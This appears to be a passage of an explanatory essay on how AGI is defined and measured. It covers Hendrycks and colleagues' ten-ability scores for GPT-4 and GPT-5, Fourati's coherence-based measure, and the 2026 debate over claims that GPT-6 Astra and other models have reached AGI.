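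Finally, the human benchmark is more useful for some purposes than for others. An employer who wants to know whether a machine can take over a job has to compare it with the people who do it now. Someone worried about engineered pandemics has less use for a measure of whether a machine has the full range of human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to create a dangerous new pathogen could arrive before or after AGI, because a system may be very dangerous without having every ability of an educated adult.

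### Ten abilities and one score

For Hendrycks and colleagues, an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They get their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used version of the hierarchy with g at the top. The theory summarises more than a century of research on how people's test scores correlate. The definition leaves out physical abilities such as touch and movement, and gives each of ten broad mental abilities 10% of the total:

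| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The tasks are often simple, such as judging whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme or saying what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete. GPT-5's most serious weakness was that it could not learn lasting information from experience.

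Developers can partly hide this weakness by letting a model read a very long record of past work, or by connecting it to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. They are right that rereading a long record is slow and takes a lot of computation. But people use notes and libraries in similar ways, and we face the same choice about whether to count such help as we did with Otto's notebook.

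Another weakness of the list is that, like g, it comes from differences between people, so it might omit an ability that all people share and a machine lacks.

These scores are now old. In August 2026 the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also uses the original table for its frontier model. The table is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra or other recent models would score.

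### Which humans?

Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, doing which tasks, and with what help and effort. Majumdar makes the same complaint about "human-level". People differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, so the phrase has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a group and conditions.

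Hendrycks and colleagues choose a well-educated adult as their yardstick, and meeting this standard takes broad knowledge. Test-takers may have to analyse the American civil rights movement, name the Big Five personality traits, punctuate English and do mathematics up to calculus. The researchers acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral.

The Yandruwandha who kept John King alive would have lost nearly all the marks for reading, writing and school mathematics. They would also have lost many for general knowledge, although they knew how to live where educated explorers starved. Translating the questions would not solve this, because the choice of subjects favours people who have been to a particular kind of school. A test of how quickly people learn an unfamiliar subject would be fairer, but some subjects would still suit some people's earlier experience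 better than others'.

The required level is also unusually high. A score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in everything the test covers, not merely someone with a degree. Many educated adults would presumably miss some marks, so if only a perfect score counts as general intelligence, they don't have it, even though humans are supposed to be the model. Giving the whole test to a large and varied group of people would show the range of human scores.

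Google DeepMind's 2023 *Levels of AGI* framework has a related difficulty. Its "competent" level requires a system to do at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of tasks, but the skilled adults are different people for each task. A system that matched the median surgeon, translator and accountant would therefore match a composite of different people rather than any real person.

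### Why 58% falls to 24%

A total score can hide a complete failure in one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that an AI scoring 90% could still be severely impaired if it had no long-term memory, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a single score that penalises uneven ability.

It uses a family of averages. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, the average at a setting p is

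((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give weak scores more influence. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean is used instead, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. A system that scores 60 on both of two abilities has the same ordinary average as one that scores 100 and 20. The even system scores 60 at every p, but the uneven one falls from 60 at p = 1 to about 45 at p = 0 and about 33 at p = −1.

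Fourati averages the results over all values of p from 1 to −1. GPT-5 scores 58% at p = 1, one point more than the published total. It scores 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0, and almost nothing at −0.5 and −1. GPT-5's average is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

Almost all of that drop comes from GPT-5's score of 0% for storing long-term memories. If it had scored 30% there, with no other change, its overall score would have been about 55%. The size of the drop also depends on which number replaces the zero. Fourati uses a tiny positive number because a true zero would make some of the calculations impossible. If the zero were replaced with 1% instead, GPT-5 would score about 36% overall.

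Fourati has a good reason to penalise gaps, since a failure in one ability can block tasks that need several. But the measure gives strange results for people. A blind person with full marks for the other nine abilities would have an ordinary average of 90% but an overall score below 40%. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events after brain surgery in 1953, had an IQ of 112 two years later. He was severely disabled, but it would be odd to infer from one near-zero score that he had hardly any general intelligence.

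Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to the roughly 10% and 18% that two versions of the model scored on an earlier version of the ARC benchmark. This is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of human-like abilities are on different scales. Making the puzzles easier would raise the first without changing the second. A better check would be whether the measure predicts systems' success at long, varied jobs more accurately than the ordinary average does.

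### Claims that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, an essay in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They pointed out that we call people intelligent without expecting them to be perfect or to know every field. They also argued that intelligence need not resemble human intelligence. Their evidence included conversation tests in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and results good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

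Goldfeder and colleagues answer that language alone is not enough for intelligence, and they treat such claims as a symptom of confusion about the term. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about test scores is a better answer, because fluent conversation and olympiad results are less reliable signs of other abilities in a machine than in a person. Chen and colleagues are right to demand no more of a machine than of a person, but we may need to test more of the machine's abilities directly.

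Other claims came from company leaders. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which finds no agreed definition of AGI, reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI. She noted that Anthropic's model Claude could code about as well as the company's top engineers. This evidence is impressive, but it covers only one field, so it cannot show that the model's abilities are broad.

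After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more tentative at the launch. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he expected people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He also said he personally thought "we're there".

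AGI Society notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, made the same complaint about Huang and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* replies by accusing Marcus of changing his standard. He had helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, but now relied on ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

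Forrester, a consultancy, is right that some of those tasks are extremely demanding. They include writing Pulitzer-worthy books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries, which hardly anyone can do. But Marcus and Brundage published the tasks in December 2024, almost a year before the definition appeared, so Marcus did not invent them in response to Astra. He has endorsed both the tasks and the definition, though they set standards of very different difficulty.

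OpenAI's charter sets a third standard, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, but 41.4% on a test of automating work with many steps. These results show progress towards the charter's standard, but not that Astra has met it, because the tests cover only a small part of the economy and the scores don't compare Astra with human workers.

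### Definition or evidence?

Aguilera Briones tested how much the answer depends on the definition of AGI. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judged it by several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on human test profiles or learning efficiency, and economic definitions left it undecided without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, so others might classify some cases differently.

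He concludes that more evidence about what systems can do will not necessarily end the dispute, because people value different things. He is right about systems that meet some definitions and fail others, but evidence can still reduce the disagreement. The claim failed on learning efficiency partly because the best competition entry of 2025 had solved only 24% of a set of ARC puzzles. Astra's results on the newer ARC games greatly weaken that objection, whichever harness we prefer.

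The definition of AGI determines whether it must have a lasting memory, a body or the ability to make great discoveries, so running more tests on Astra cannot settle those questions. Once someone has chosen a standard, the remaining questions are factual, and researchers can check whether a model remembers last week's work without rereading a record of it, whether it can do most jobs as well as the people who now hold them, and how quickly it learns a subject that neither its developers nor its training data prepared it for.
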